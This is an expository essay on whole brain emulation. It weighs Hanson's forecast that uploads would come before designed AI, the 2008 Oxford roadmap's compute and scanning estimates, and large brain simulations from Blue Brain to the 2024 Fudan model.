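Alexander liked the book but thought Hanson had the order backwards. Engineers had repeatedly built machines that did the work of living things before they understood the biology. They made cars by working out the physics of combustion engines, without imitating the proteins in muscle. The Wright brothers took inspiration from birds, but their first plane did not flap its wings. Power stations burn coal or split uranium instead of copying the chemistry cells use to release energy from food. Alexander argued that even slavishly copying biology is very hard, so he expected designed AI to arrive first.

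In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson did not respond to this point. He claimed "less expertise" on how likely his scenario was than on what would follow from it, and spent his reply defending the value of the uploads' lives. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, he made an argument that could serve as an answer, though the post does not mention aircraft.

Hanson reduced the choice between uploads and other AI to a question about complexity. AI designers have to find a program that can replace nearly everything useful a brain does, while builders of uploads have to replace only what each cell does for the brain. Builders of uploads also need scanners and computers, but if cells turn out to be simple, they can scan in less detail and use smaller machines. A brain cannot be simpler than its own cells, but the simplest program that does a brain's work could be simpler than the simplest adequate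 model of a cell. Hanson thought that people who expected AI soon might be assuming something like this.

He thought it unlikely. People do a very wide range of tasks, and even if a simple system could manage any one of them, managing them all might take a complex system. In the parts of the brain that researchers had already emulated, such as those that first process sights and sounds, the cells seemed to be doing something fairly simple.

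Hanson attributed the opposite view, that intelligence is essentially simple, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had once written for the same blog. In 2008 the two debated in a long series of posts, later collected in a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. They argued mainly about whether a single AI could "go foom", improving itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson wrote a post on uploads, "Emulations Go Foom", and the researcher Carl Shulman followed with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff".

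The dispute affects which technology would come first because, if intelligence depends on a few simple principles, somebody might discover them suddenly, and slow progress until then would be a poor guide to the date. Hanson was sceptical that a "great grand theory" would make everything easier. He wrote in the book, in a passage Alexander quotes, that the sudden scenario "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander thought this unfair from someone who expected most of civilisation to pass from humans to uploads within a year or two.

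Aircraft show that engineers can sometimes achieve what an animal does without copying the animal, but they don't show that this is true of intelligence. A plane needs lift and control, and can't do most of what a bird does, such as feed itself or raise young, whereas Hanson was asking for a machine that could do nearly every human job.

But in his comparison, he assumed that people would have to discover and write down the complexity of a brain's replacement. He left out the possibility of a trained network, whose designers can write a fairly short learning program and let the data supply most of the complexity.

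### Computers, scanners and cell models

Hanson thought it plausible that the technologies for uploading would be ready within a century, though none was good enough yet. He said the date depended on how detailed the models of the brain had to be, since finer detail would take longer to model and more computing to run. Even "in the worst case", he expected it to take roughly a century.

Computing had the clearest trend. To illustrate how uploads might live, Hanson assumed in 1994 that running a brain at normal speed would take 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. Schons's later estimate of 10^19 FLOP/s is about 10,000 times higher. If computers kept improving at the pace of the 1980s and 1990s, they would close that gap in 13 to 20 years, a short time in a century-long forecast.

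Critics of the uploads-first view objected that designed AI would probably need less hardware than an upload, since a designer can look for shortcuts, as Moravec did for the retina. Hanson had already accepted something close to this in 1994. In a footnote, he suggested that existing hardware might be good enough for a slow AI that interacted little with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer. But he thought the obstacle to AI was software. Programmers might have computers as powerful as a brain for a long time without knowing how to make them intelligent, and uploading would let them skip that problem.

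This reply works only if better hardware does little to help people find the software. Faster computers let AI researchers test more ideas and train larger systems, so the cheap computing Hanson was counting on for uploads could also lead to designed AI sooner.

Hanson cited Merkle's 1989 plan for scanning. Cell models had no comparable trend. Alexander complained that Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists when scanning and simulation might be ready, and had cited only a few enthusiastic futurists for his estimate of "roughly a century or so". Hanson observed in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* that few neuroscientists publicly predicted that emulation would come soon, and that nobody had bothered to survey them. Alexander also mentioned that researchers were having trouble simulating a worm with only a few hundred neurons. He thought the comparison with AI was becoming embarrassing,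 since AI programs could beat chess grandmasters while these researchers were still trying to make the simulated worm wriggle.

Sandberg and Bostrom made a more careful version of the argument from trends in their 2008 roadmap. They wrote that emulation appeared to have a well-defined goal that researchers might reach by extending existing technology, while for AI there was no "clear metric of how far we are from success". This makes emulation easier to plan, because an engineer can calculate how many image points a brain scan requires and how fast microscopes collect them, but not how many ideas are still missing from a theory of intelligence. The advantage is limited, though, because the amount of scanning and computing depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which Sandberg and Bostrom left open. Knowing what work remains on emulation also doesn't show that it would take less time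 than AI.

### Hanson's poll of AI researchers

Hanson at first based his claim that AI was progressing slowly on his own experience. In August 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI, 21 years after presenting a paper in the field. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences as true of the video and 7.9 percent as describing an important event in it. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive", given how hard the problem was.

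At the conference he asked a few people who had been in the field for 20 years how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability. They roughly agreed with his own estimate of 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. He went on asking experts when he met them, until 2017. He wanted them to judge their subfield as people had defined it 20 years earlier, so that they wouldn't pick out areas that had since done well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page that the forecasting research group kept updating, lists the answers. They include the following:

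| Subfield | Expert and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | none noticeable |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | none noticeable |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not given |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | past human level before the period began | not given |
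| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | less than 1% | faster |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster in the last five years |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster in the last five years |

If a field covers 10 percent of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years at that rate. At 5 percent, it takes 400. Hanson therefore concluded that human-level AI was two to four centuries away if software went on improving as it had. In 2012 he had written more cautiously that there was probably at least a century to go and "maybe a great many centuries".

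Hanson's sample was small and informal. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that reviewed surveys of AI forecasts, gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a group not selected by objective criteria. Alexander objected that Hanson preferred these conversations to published surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. Alexander also questioned why progress should stay so slow as research budgets grew. The book's answer was that progress usually increases by a much smaller proportion than funding does, but the study it cited was about government spending on agricultural research.

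In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson reasonably replied that the median forecast in published surveys had long put AI thirty years away, and that estimates of recent progress within subfields implied a much slower pace. He thought experts knew more about past progress in their own subfield than about when AI as a whole would succeed.

But a larger survey in 2016 got very different answers to nearly the same question. Researchers asked machine-learning specialists how far their area had come since they started working in it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) extrapolated both sets of answers from 2020. Hanson's sample implied a median of another 372 years, and the 107 usable answers from 2016 implied 36. Hanson suggested that the results might differ because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the larger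 survey, the median was 142 years among the eight people with that much experience and 24 among those with less than ten years, so experience seems to explain part of the gap.

AI Impacts offered two explanations for the effect of experience. Newer researchers may overestimate the progress they have seen, or progress may have sped up, in which case the averages from experienced researchers include many slow early years. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said progress in their area was accelerating. Hanson recorded whether the pace had changed for nine people in his sample, and four of them reported acceleration, all between 2014 and 2016.

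A forecast made by dividing, as Hanson's was, can be far too long if progress accelerates. Suppose an ability doubles every two years. It will go from 10 percent of the target to the full target in less than seven years, but someone who had watched it for the 20 years before it reached 10 percent and divided as Hanson did would expect to wait another 180 years. The experts could therefore have been right about how little their fields had achieved, and a forecast based on their estimates could still have been poor.

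Hanson's conclusion about the order depended on the choice of sample. If uploads were a century away, they would arrive before designed AI according to the eight veterans' median estimate of 142 years, but more than 60 years after it according to the median for the whole survey.

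## The Oxford roadmap of 2008 and its dates

Hanson and Merkle took part in a workshop on whole brain emulation that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The participants received a paper beforehand and suggested additions to it. Sandberg and Bostrom combined the paper with these additions and published the result as the roadmap in 2008.

The roadmap lists thirteen participants. Kenneth Hayworth was working on a machine at Harvard that cut brain tissue into ultrathin sections and collected them on tape. Bruce McCormick, who died later that year, had worked on a microscope that sliced and imaged a block of tissue in one step. John Fiala reconstructed neurons from electron microscope images, and Robert Freitas studied medical nanotechnology. A few philosophers also took part. The group was well informed but not a cross-section of neuroscience. At least three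 members (Merkle, Hanson and Eugene Leitl) had already published on how to build emulations or what would follow from them.

The workshop left out ethics, personal identity, theories of mind and the effects on society. The roadmap also gives no probability that anyone will ever succeed. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft, and Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, later started a group to revise it.

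Nobody could yet build an emulation, so Sandberg and Bostrom worried about untestable claims. They adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone proposing a technology that doesn't exist yet should list the untested assumptions behind it and the experiments that would test them.

### How much of the brain to model

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale proposed by Fiala, which has eleven levels from the most abstract to the most detailed. Level 1 represents the brain's work as high-level information processing, as programmers did in classic AI. Level 2 keeps only the connections between brain regions, and level 3 keeps only the average activity of groups of neurons. Individual spiking neurons appear at level 4. Higher-numbered levels add electrical, chemical and molecular detail, down to quantum interactions at level 11.

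The more detailed levels require less understanding of the brain but more computing. To build a level 1 model, researchers would have to work out what every area of the brain does. They understand the mechanics of single molecules much better, but a model that tracked every molecule in a brain would need about 10^43 FLOP/s.

In an informal poll on which level would be enough, the consensus was somewhere between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about abstract models. Two others thought that some parts might need level 8 or 9 until researchers learned what they could leave out.

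| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Speed (FLOP/s) | Year affordable, supercomputer trend | Year affordable, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | Each neuron's firing and the changing state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5, electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of the cell | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
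| 6, metabolites | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1,000,000 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The years are when Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human brain in real time.

Fiala thought that a model needed at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or below to capture the full effects of ion channels, chemical signals inside cells and unreliable synapses. Other participants set the minimum for an individual brain at level 5. These were guesses by a handful of people. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4.

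### How they calculated the dates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated speed by multiplying the number of things a program must update, the operations each update takes, and the number of updates a second. At level 6 they divided the brain's neurons into 10^16 compartments and tracked 100 substances in each. That makes 10^18 state variables, the quantities that the program has to keep up to date. They allowed 1,000 operations for each and 10,000 time steps a second:

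10^18 state variables × 10^3 operations × 10^4 steps a second = 10^25 FLOP/s

At one byte per variable, the memory comes to 10^18 bytes, or a million terabytes.

The printed totals for the other two levels don't match their inputs. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections, with 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second. Counting connections gives 10^19 FLOP/s and counting neurons gives 10^15, but the printed total is 10^18, which would be right if each connection took one operation per step. For level 5, they say each compartment takes 1,000 operations per millisecond, then multiply by 10,000 steps a second, as though each step took 1,000 operations. Read literally, their inputs give 10^21, a tenth of the printed total. In an appendix they put nearly the same model at only 1.2 × 10^18, apparently by treating a millisecond's work as a second's.

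Sandberg and Bostrom described the inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". They thought precision was unnecessary because making the model ten times as complex would delay the date by only about five years.

The roadmap got its dates by extending two trends. Since 1993, the speed of the leading supercomputers had grown tenfold every 3.7 years. The amount of computation a dollar could buy in an ordinary computer had grown tenfold about every 6.4 years. The roadmap used the first trend for an optimistic estimate and the second for a cautious one. More detailed models require more tenfold increases, so the gap between the two estimates grows from 23 years at level 4 to 43 years at level 6.

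The supercomputer dates also seem to be matched to the wrong price. Sandberg and Bostrom started from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that reached about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost roughly $100 million. If speed grows tenfold every 3.7 years, a $100 million machine reaches the three levels in 2019, 2033 and 2044, which are the years they give for a $1 million machine. On the same trend, a $1 million machine reaches them in 2026, 2041 and 2052. Though the difference would hardly matter to a government, it matters to Hanson's scenario, in which uploads have to be cheap enough to compete for ordinary jobs.

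The trends might not last that long either. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a study which found that heat would become the main problem for large parallel machines, and which expected them to level off somewhere between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. That is enough for level 4 but not for level 5 as they costed it. They replied that computing had already survived several changes of technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and they listed possible successors such as optical and superconducting circuits. (The first machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers to pass 10^18 FLOP/s did so in 2022.)

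Memory looked like an easier problem than processing. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimated that $1 million would buy enough memory for levels 4 and 5 in 2019 and for level 6 in 2029. But it also noted that memory chips were gaining capacity much faster than speed, so updating everything in memory would take longer and longer. This mismatch has since made memory a tighter constraint than processing.

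The roadmap's "rough conclusion" was that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a person, so the computing power to emulate one would arrive 11 years earlier than for a human on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the commodity trend. The supercomputer trend comfortably supports the mid-century date for humans, even at the corrected price. The commodity trend gives 2068, and bringing that forward to 2049 would take a budget of $1 billion.

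All of these are the *earliest* years in which a computer could run the model, if one existed. Later writers have sometimes mistaken the roadmap for a forecast of when emulation will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for instance, attributes to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap a probability of about 50 percent for emulation by 2064, but Sandberg published that figure separately in 2014.

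### Scanning at five nanometres

The choice of level also determines how finely to scan. The workshop agreed that, to follow the thinnest axons, each image point should measure 5 by 5 nanometres on the face of a section and 50 nanometres in depth, about the thickness of the section. A human brain contains about 1.1 × 10^21 points of that size. Electron microscopes could already resolve this much detail, so Sandberg and Bostrom thought that for levels 4 and 5 the remaining difficulty was the amount of tissue to be scanned.

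In one example, the tissue to be imaged was 10 cubic millimetres of the visual system. A microscope that shaves a block and photographs each new face, at 100,000 points a second, would take about 2,000 years. Hayworth's machine could cut the same volume into sections in about three months. Sections on tape take a stronger stain, which lets the microscope work ten times faster, but imaging everything would still take 200 years. Keeping the sections saves the most time, because researchers could photograph them coarsely, pick out the neurons they wanted, and then image only perhaps a thousandth of the volume in detail, which would take a few months.

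An emulation needs the whole brain, so this shortcut helps much less. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined that 1,000 cutting machines, each ten times as fast as the existing one, would slice a human brain in three and a half years. Then 1,000 microscopes, each with 1,000 electron beams, would record 10^12 points a second. If only a tenth of the brain needed full resolution, the imaging would take just under four years. They thought such microscopes could exist within ten years because the chip industry was already developing multi-beam machines to draw circuits.

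In a blog reply to the roadmap, *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap* (2010), Doug Clow found this the least believable part of the plan, difficult "to the point of impossibility". He argued that microscopes with enough resolution can't cover enough brain, which was true of the microscopes of the time. But his objection is about speed, and engineers can often work faster by running many machines at once, so it is a stronger objection to the cost and the date than to the possibility of ever doing it.

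### What has to be true of brains

The whole plan depends on brains having scale separation, and more money would not help if they lacked it. A modeller can leave out fine detail only where small processes differ so much from larger ones in size, speed or energy that the larger ones don't depend on that detail. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that brains have at least one such cut-off between atoms and whole brain regions.

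Sandberg and Bostrom suggested several possible cut-offs below which an emulation could leave out finer detail. At the synapse, a simple rule for how signals and connection strengths change might replace the underlying chemistry. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing a synapse's strength, but many of them may duplicate one another in doing a few basic jobs. A model might also track the concentrations of molecules instead of each single molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it less likely that a model could treat whole columns of cortical neurons as units.

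The evidence on how much detail an emulation would need was mixed. In one experiment, stimulating a single neuron was enough to influence an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so small disturbances can grow until they affect behaviour. This is a problem for models that average over groups of neurons, but it doesn't rule out ignoring detail below some level inside the cell. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had found a two-variable neuron model that reproduced 21 features of real firing patterns with about a hundredth of the computing that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations need. But his comparison covered only the cell body and left out any computing the dendrites do.

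Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if no such cut-off existed. They proposed to look for one by modelling a small piece of brain at several levels of detail and comparing each model with the real tissue. If a model matched the tissue, its level of detail would be sufficient for that piece. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the model might be too coarse or might have the wrong parameters, and its builders could always try a more detailed one. Clow regarded scale separation as a big unknown but agreed that experiments could test it.

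The proposal also assumes that a practical computer can run the model at the level required, and this assumption stops the retreat. If the only cut-off were at single molecules, the hardware would not be available until 2111, even on the supercomputer trend. Experiments could therefore defeat the proposal for practical purposes by showing that every level computers can handle is too coarse, without proving that brains have no scale separation at all.

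Emulation also requires scientists to be able to understand the brain's parts well enough to model them accurately. Repeated failure to reproduce the behaviour of a single cell or synapse, even after measuring everything about it at the chosen level of detail, would be evidence that they cannot. Taking these measurements was a large task in 2008. One database of cortical neurons recorded 135 electrical, 234 geometric and 51 genetic properties.

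Even with a good model of each type of part, an emulation needs settings for every individual part, and the scan has to supply them. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating these settings the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting a scan. For example, many synapses are "silent": they lack a particular receptor and pass on no signal until stimulation activates them, but they look the same as working synapses under an electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that an additional stain could reveal the receptor. For the general problem, they suggested imaging a piece of nervous system whose workings were already known and checking whether software could recover those workings from the images.

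Sandberg and Bostrom require a model to have all the "relevant properties" of a brain, and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks in *Everything and More* which properties those are. If a wiring diagram is enough, he considers emulation a very hard but feasible engineering task. If the brain's chemistry matters too, he thinks the path is much less clear. He describes the uncertainty fairly, but the workshop's consensus already went well beyond a wiring diagram, since even level 4 includes the state of every synapse. Mandelbaum also asks whether an emulation would have conscious experiences, but it could do useful work without them.

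Sandberg and Bostrom's remaining assumptions were easier to defend:

- A computer can calculate whatever the brain does that affects behaviour. A clear example of a mental ability that no computer program could have would refute this. Some people object that brains are analogue, with quantities that vary continuously. Sandberg and Bostrom answered that a computer can use enough digits to make its rounding errors smaller than the brain's own noise. They found no evidence that the brain uses quantum computing, and cited estimates that the necessary quantum states would vanish about ten orders of magnitude too quickly to affect neural activity.
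- Nobody has to understand the whole brain. If rhythmic firing turns out to be essential to thought, for example, a correct model of the cells will produce the rhythm whether or not its builders know what it is for. The assumption would be wrong if a model with accurate parts and connections still failed until somebody supplied a theory of the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that builders would need *some* understanding of higher functions, if only to tell whether the emulation was working.
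- A model needs the brain and only some parts of the body. It would fail if accurate behaviour turned out to depend on simulating the body in full. The spinal cord does some learning of its own, so an emulation without the original cord might spend months relearning how to move. But the cord weighs only 2.5 percent as much as the brain, and scanning it as well would add little work.

The roadmap also assumed that a scan of dead tissue would be enough, although it would miss the brain's ongoing activity. People whose brain activity temporarily stops when they nearly drown in very cold water are still themselves after they recover, so an emulation would probably lose only its most recent memories.

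### From a worm to a person

The roadmap has two phases. In the first, researchers settle the open questions on small pieces of tissue. They find the right level of detail, show that they can work out function from a scan, and build an automated pipeline that takes in a tissue sample and produces a working model of it. Emulating one part of a nervous system, such as a retina, would show that the method works. The second phase applies the same pipeline to larger and larger brains:

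1. A very simple animal with a fixed set of neurons, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302
2. A snail or an insect, including its ability to learn
3. A mouse or rat
4. A larger mammal
5. A human

An unusually direct test of a snail or insect emulation would be to train the animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation responded as trained. A program that had only learned to imitate the species would be unlikely to show that individual's habits.

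Sandberg and Bostrom attached no dates to these steps, but they wrote that there did not appear to be "any obstacles to attempting to emulate an invertebrate organism today". Existing computers could run compartment models of a snail, ant or fruit fly brain, and existing microscopes could show the synapses. Biologists had published the worm's complete wiring in 1986 but still lacked detailed electrical measurements of its cells, probably because the neurons are so small. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that snails or flies might be better subjects. By Schons's criteria, no attempt on any animal had fully succeeded by 2026.

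### What they expected to hold emulation back

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that the most likely limits were computing power and the money to build large scanning and processing facilities. They expected neuroscientists' models to improve through "relatively business-as-usual development", but thought working out function from images would take a research push.

This is hard to reconcile with Sandberg and Bostrom's view that estimating the settings from images was the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan. Elsewhere in the roadmap, they explain why some technologies are easier to predict than others. Computers improve because there is a huge market for them, regardless of any interest in brain emulation. Microscopy and brain modelling depend on smaller and less reliable research budgets. Automated identification of cells, synapses and their properties had hardly any use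 outside emulation, and very few people worked on it. They therefore considered it among the hardest areas to forecast and did not feel able to date it as they had dated computing.

The shortage of people continued. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation. Money for scanning did turn out to be a serious obstacle, mainly because people have to check the results. Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion.

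Sandberg and Bostrom thought that whichever technology matured last would determine how suddenly emulation arrived. If computing power matured last, people would see emulated insects, then mice, then monkeys, and would have time to prepare. If image interpretation or neuron modelling matured last, computers might by then be fast enough for any brain, and researchers could go from emulating simple animals to emulating people very quickly.

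The roadmap made no such estimate for AI, so its dates can't show which would come first. It said that if AI came first, some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating a brain would disappear, although a powerful AI might also speed up neuroscience and help to complete an emulation. It also said that emulation research could itself lead to AI first. If researchers learned to simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules efficiently, they might be able to use them as a general learning system without copying anybody's brain.

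## Large brain simulations, 2005 to 2026

When the Oxford workshop met in 2007, a few groups were already running large models of brain tissue on supercomputers. The only complete wiring diagram was of a worm's nervous system, so these groups filled in the connections from averages, rules or coarse scans. Their work shows how far computing power alone can take brain modelling. By the 2020s, their models had as many neurons as the human brain.

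### The Blue Brain Project

In July 2005, the neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, with an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. He began with a single cortical column, a small block of tissue spanning all the layers of the cortex. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project drew mainly on 15,000 experiments on the part of the rat cortex that processes touch.

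Markram and about 80 co-authors published their main result in the journal *Cell* in 2015. They modelled 0.3 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Each neuron was a multi-compartment model with equations for its ion channels and branches traced from real cells. The team sorted the cells into 55 types by layer and shape. Experimenters had measured the connections for only a small fraction of the 3,025 possible pairings of a sending type with a receiving type.

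To fill in the rest, the team packed the digital cells into a virtual block at the density found in each layer. Software then listed every point where an axon passed close enough to another cell to form a synapse. This produced far too many contacts, so the team deleted some until the average number of synapses per connected pair and the average number of synapse-forming swellings along the axons matched real tissue. About 8 million connected pairs remained. The team set the strength and timing of their synapses by generalising from the few pairings that experimenters had measured.

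Without further tuning, the model reproduced a range of laboratory results. For example, like living cortex, it contained some neurons that fired in step with the cells around them and others that fired independently. This suggests that the average behaviour of a small circuit depends largely on its cell types and on rough statistics of its wiring.

The tests could not show whether the individual connections were right, and there was reason to doubt that they were. A few months earlier, Narayanan Kasthuri and colleagues had mapped a much smaller piece of mouse cortex with an electron microscope and found that closeness alone does not predict which cells connect. A block wired from averages also contains nothing any particular rat has learned.

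Blue Brain later published a model of a larger part of the rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and about 14 billion synapses. A rat's brain has roughly 200 million neurons, so the model covered about 2 percent of them. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, gives a looser figure of less than 10 percent of the brain. The project ended in 2024, after almost 20 years.

### IBM's "cat-scale" simulation

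A second group, led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, simulated very large numbers of very simple neurons. Its 2007 mouse-scale model had 8 million randomly connected point neurons. In November 2009 the group announced a model with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, at least as many as a cat's cortex is thought to have. The team based this model's connections between regions on anatomical studies of cats.

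The 2009 model ran on 147,456 processors with 144 terabytes of memory. It ran 643 times slower than a living brain when its neurons averaged one spike per second, and the slowdown grew in proportion to the firing rate. At the 19 spikes per second that Lu and Zeng's survey lists for the model, simulating one second of activity would have taken more than three hours.

Newspapers reported that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, copying in journalists, and called the announcement a "hoax" and a "PR stunt". He objected that the simulated neurons were points, without branches or ion channels, and that researchers had been running such networks for decades. He argued that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion interacting points.

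IBM's claim was accurate as a count of neurons and synapses, which the team gave in its paper's title. Markram was right that those counts are little evidence of whether a model works like a cat's brain. But his own model, with its more detailed neurons, also lacked measured wiring, and nobody had shown that the extra detail was necessary. Modha was working at level 4 of the roadmap and Markram at level 5, and the workshop participants had not been able to say which level was enough.

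### The Human Brain Project

Markram had made a larger claim a few months before, at the TED conference in Oxford in July 2009. He said that "it is not impossible to build a human brain" and that his team could do it in ten years, which meant by 2019. Under the roadmap's faster trend, computers would be powerful enough for level 4 in 2019, but not for the detailed neurons that Blue Brain used until 2033. His forecast was therefore about 14 years too early on hardware alone, leaving aside where the data would come from.

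In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal as one of two flagship research projects, each to receive about €1 billion over ten years. The Human Brain Project began that October. Its best-known aim was to simulate the human brain, though it also planned shared databases, computing services and brain-inspired chips. The €1 billion included contributions the organisers hoped to get from national governments and partners. The project eventually cost about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million.

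Many neuroscientists thought the Human Brain Project's aim was wrong. In July 2014 more than 150 of them sent an open letter to the European Commission, and over 750 eventually signed it. The immediate cause was the leadership's decision to drop a programme on cognition from the core of the project. The signatories said the project was so narrow that it would probably miss its goals, and that its leaders made decisions without enough openness. They asked for an independent review and threatened a boycott. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called the attempt to simulate the human brain on a large scale "radically premature".

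The project's leaders replied that neuroscience was already producing more data than anyone could combine, and that a shared model would give researchers somewhere to put it and help them see what was missing. Markram pointed out that the Human Genome Project had also faced strong opposition before it succeeded. The comparison was imperfect because geneticists knew what a finished genome would look like and how to check it, whereas there was no agreed test for a simulated brain.

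Wolfgang Marquardt, who ran the Jülich research centre in Germany, led a mediation between the two sides. In March 2015 his committee accepted most of the criticisms. It found that the project had raised unrealistic expectations and recommended restoring cognitive research and sharing control more widely among the participating institutions. The project's board had by then voted to dissolve the three-member executive committee that Markram headed. From then on the project gave up simulating a whole human brain as its main goal and concentrated on tools and data for other researchers.

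When the project ended in September 2023, it left behind a three-dimensional atlas of more than 200 regions of the human brain and EBRAINS, a set of online services for brain data and models. It had also paid for work on NEST, a widely used program for simulating spiking neurons, and on two computers built for such simulations. A tool called The Virtual Brain models the average activity of populations of cells, which corresponds to level 3 of the roadmap. Doctors have been testing it in a large clinical trial to help plan epilepsy surgery.

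The project's defenders argue that this is what a research infrastructure should leave behind, and that the project got hundreds of scientists in different countries to share data and methods. In his guide, Schons credits the project with useful tools and data but says several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. That is a fair verdict on its value to neuroscience. The project had a more basic problem as an attempt at emulation, because it never set out to map a mammal's brain synapse by synapse.

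### Eighty-six billion neurons

Other groups kept increasing the number of neurons. The table lists some of the largest runs, mostly from Lu and Zeng's survey. All of them used simple neuron models except the last, which used multi-compartment models.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Source of the wiring | Seconds to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, mouse scale, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | random | 10 |
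| IBM, "cat scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | cat anatomy | 643 for each spike a second |
| IBM, Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | macaque anatomy | 388 |
| NEST on Japan's K computer, 2014 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | random | 2,481 |
| Cortex on the K computer, 2019 | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | distance between neurons | 322 |
| Cerebellum on the K computer, 2019 | 68 billion | not listed | general anatomy | 416 |
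| Fudan University, 2022 to 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | one person's MRI scans | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | mouse brain atlases | up to 32 |

The Fudan model, built in Shanghai, is the only one in the table with as many neurons as a whole human brain. To make it, Lu, Du and colleagues scanned the head of their senior author, Jianfeng Feng, and divided the images into 3-millimetre cubes (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022). They gave each cube a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter, which put 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex. They used a type of MRI that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres to set the probability that any two cubes were connected.

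An average cube of cortex contained more than 800,000 model neurons. The scans did not show which of them were connected, so the team drew those connections at random, using a standard scheme for the layers of the cortex. The scans also could not show which way a fibre carries signals.

Each cortical neuron received about 1,000 inputs and each cerebellar neuron 100, though the team acknowledged that real neurons can have as many as 10,000. The reported total of 47.8 trillion synapses for 86 billion neurons gives an average of 556 per neuron, which other writers round to 600. But the inputs listed for each region add up to only 24 trillion, about half the reported total. The team may have counted each connection twice, once for each of the two kinds of receptor it acts through.

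The model used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and ran on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons averaged 7 spikes a second, and 119 seconds when they averaged 30. The usually quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is for the busiest case. Schons reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time, which would have taken between five and ten hours.

Nobody could set trillions of synapses one at a time, so the team assumed that all synapses of the same type in the same cube came from one statistical distribution. It adjusted these distributions in a smaller model of 200 million neurons until the simulated fMRI signal followed Feng's real one, and used the same distributions in the full-sized model.

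At rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93. The fitting procedure had continually adjusted the model to follow the real signal, which makes this result less impressive. In a harder test, one of the researchers lay in a scanner and rated 30 pictures for pleasantness. The team inferred the input to the researcher's visual cortex from the scan, fed it to the model, and left the rest of the model at its resting settings. The correlation with the real brain then averaged 0.53, and it was 0.35 in the brainstem. The ratings the team predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual ratings.

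The model's input came from a brain that had already seen the pictures, not from the pictures themselves, and may have carried some information about how pleasant they were. An fMRI signal also averages over so many cells that very different networks can produce the same signal. The test therefore supports the rough map of connections between regions, but provides almost no evidence about the 86 billion individual neurons.

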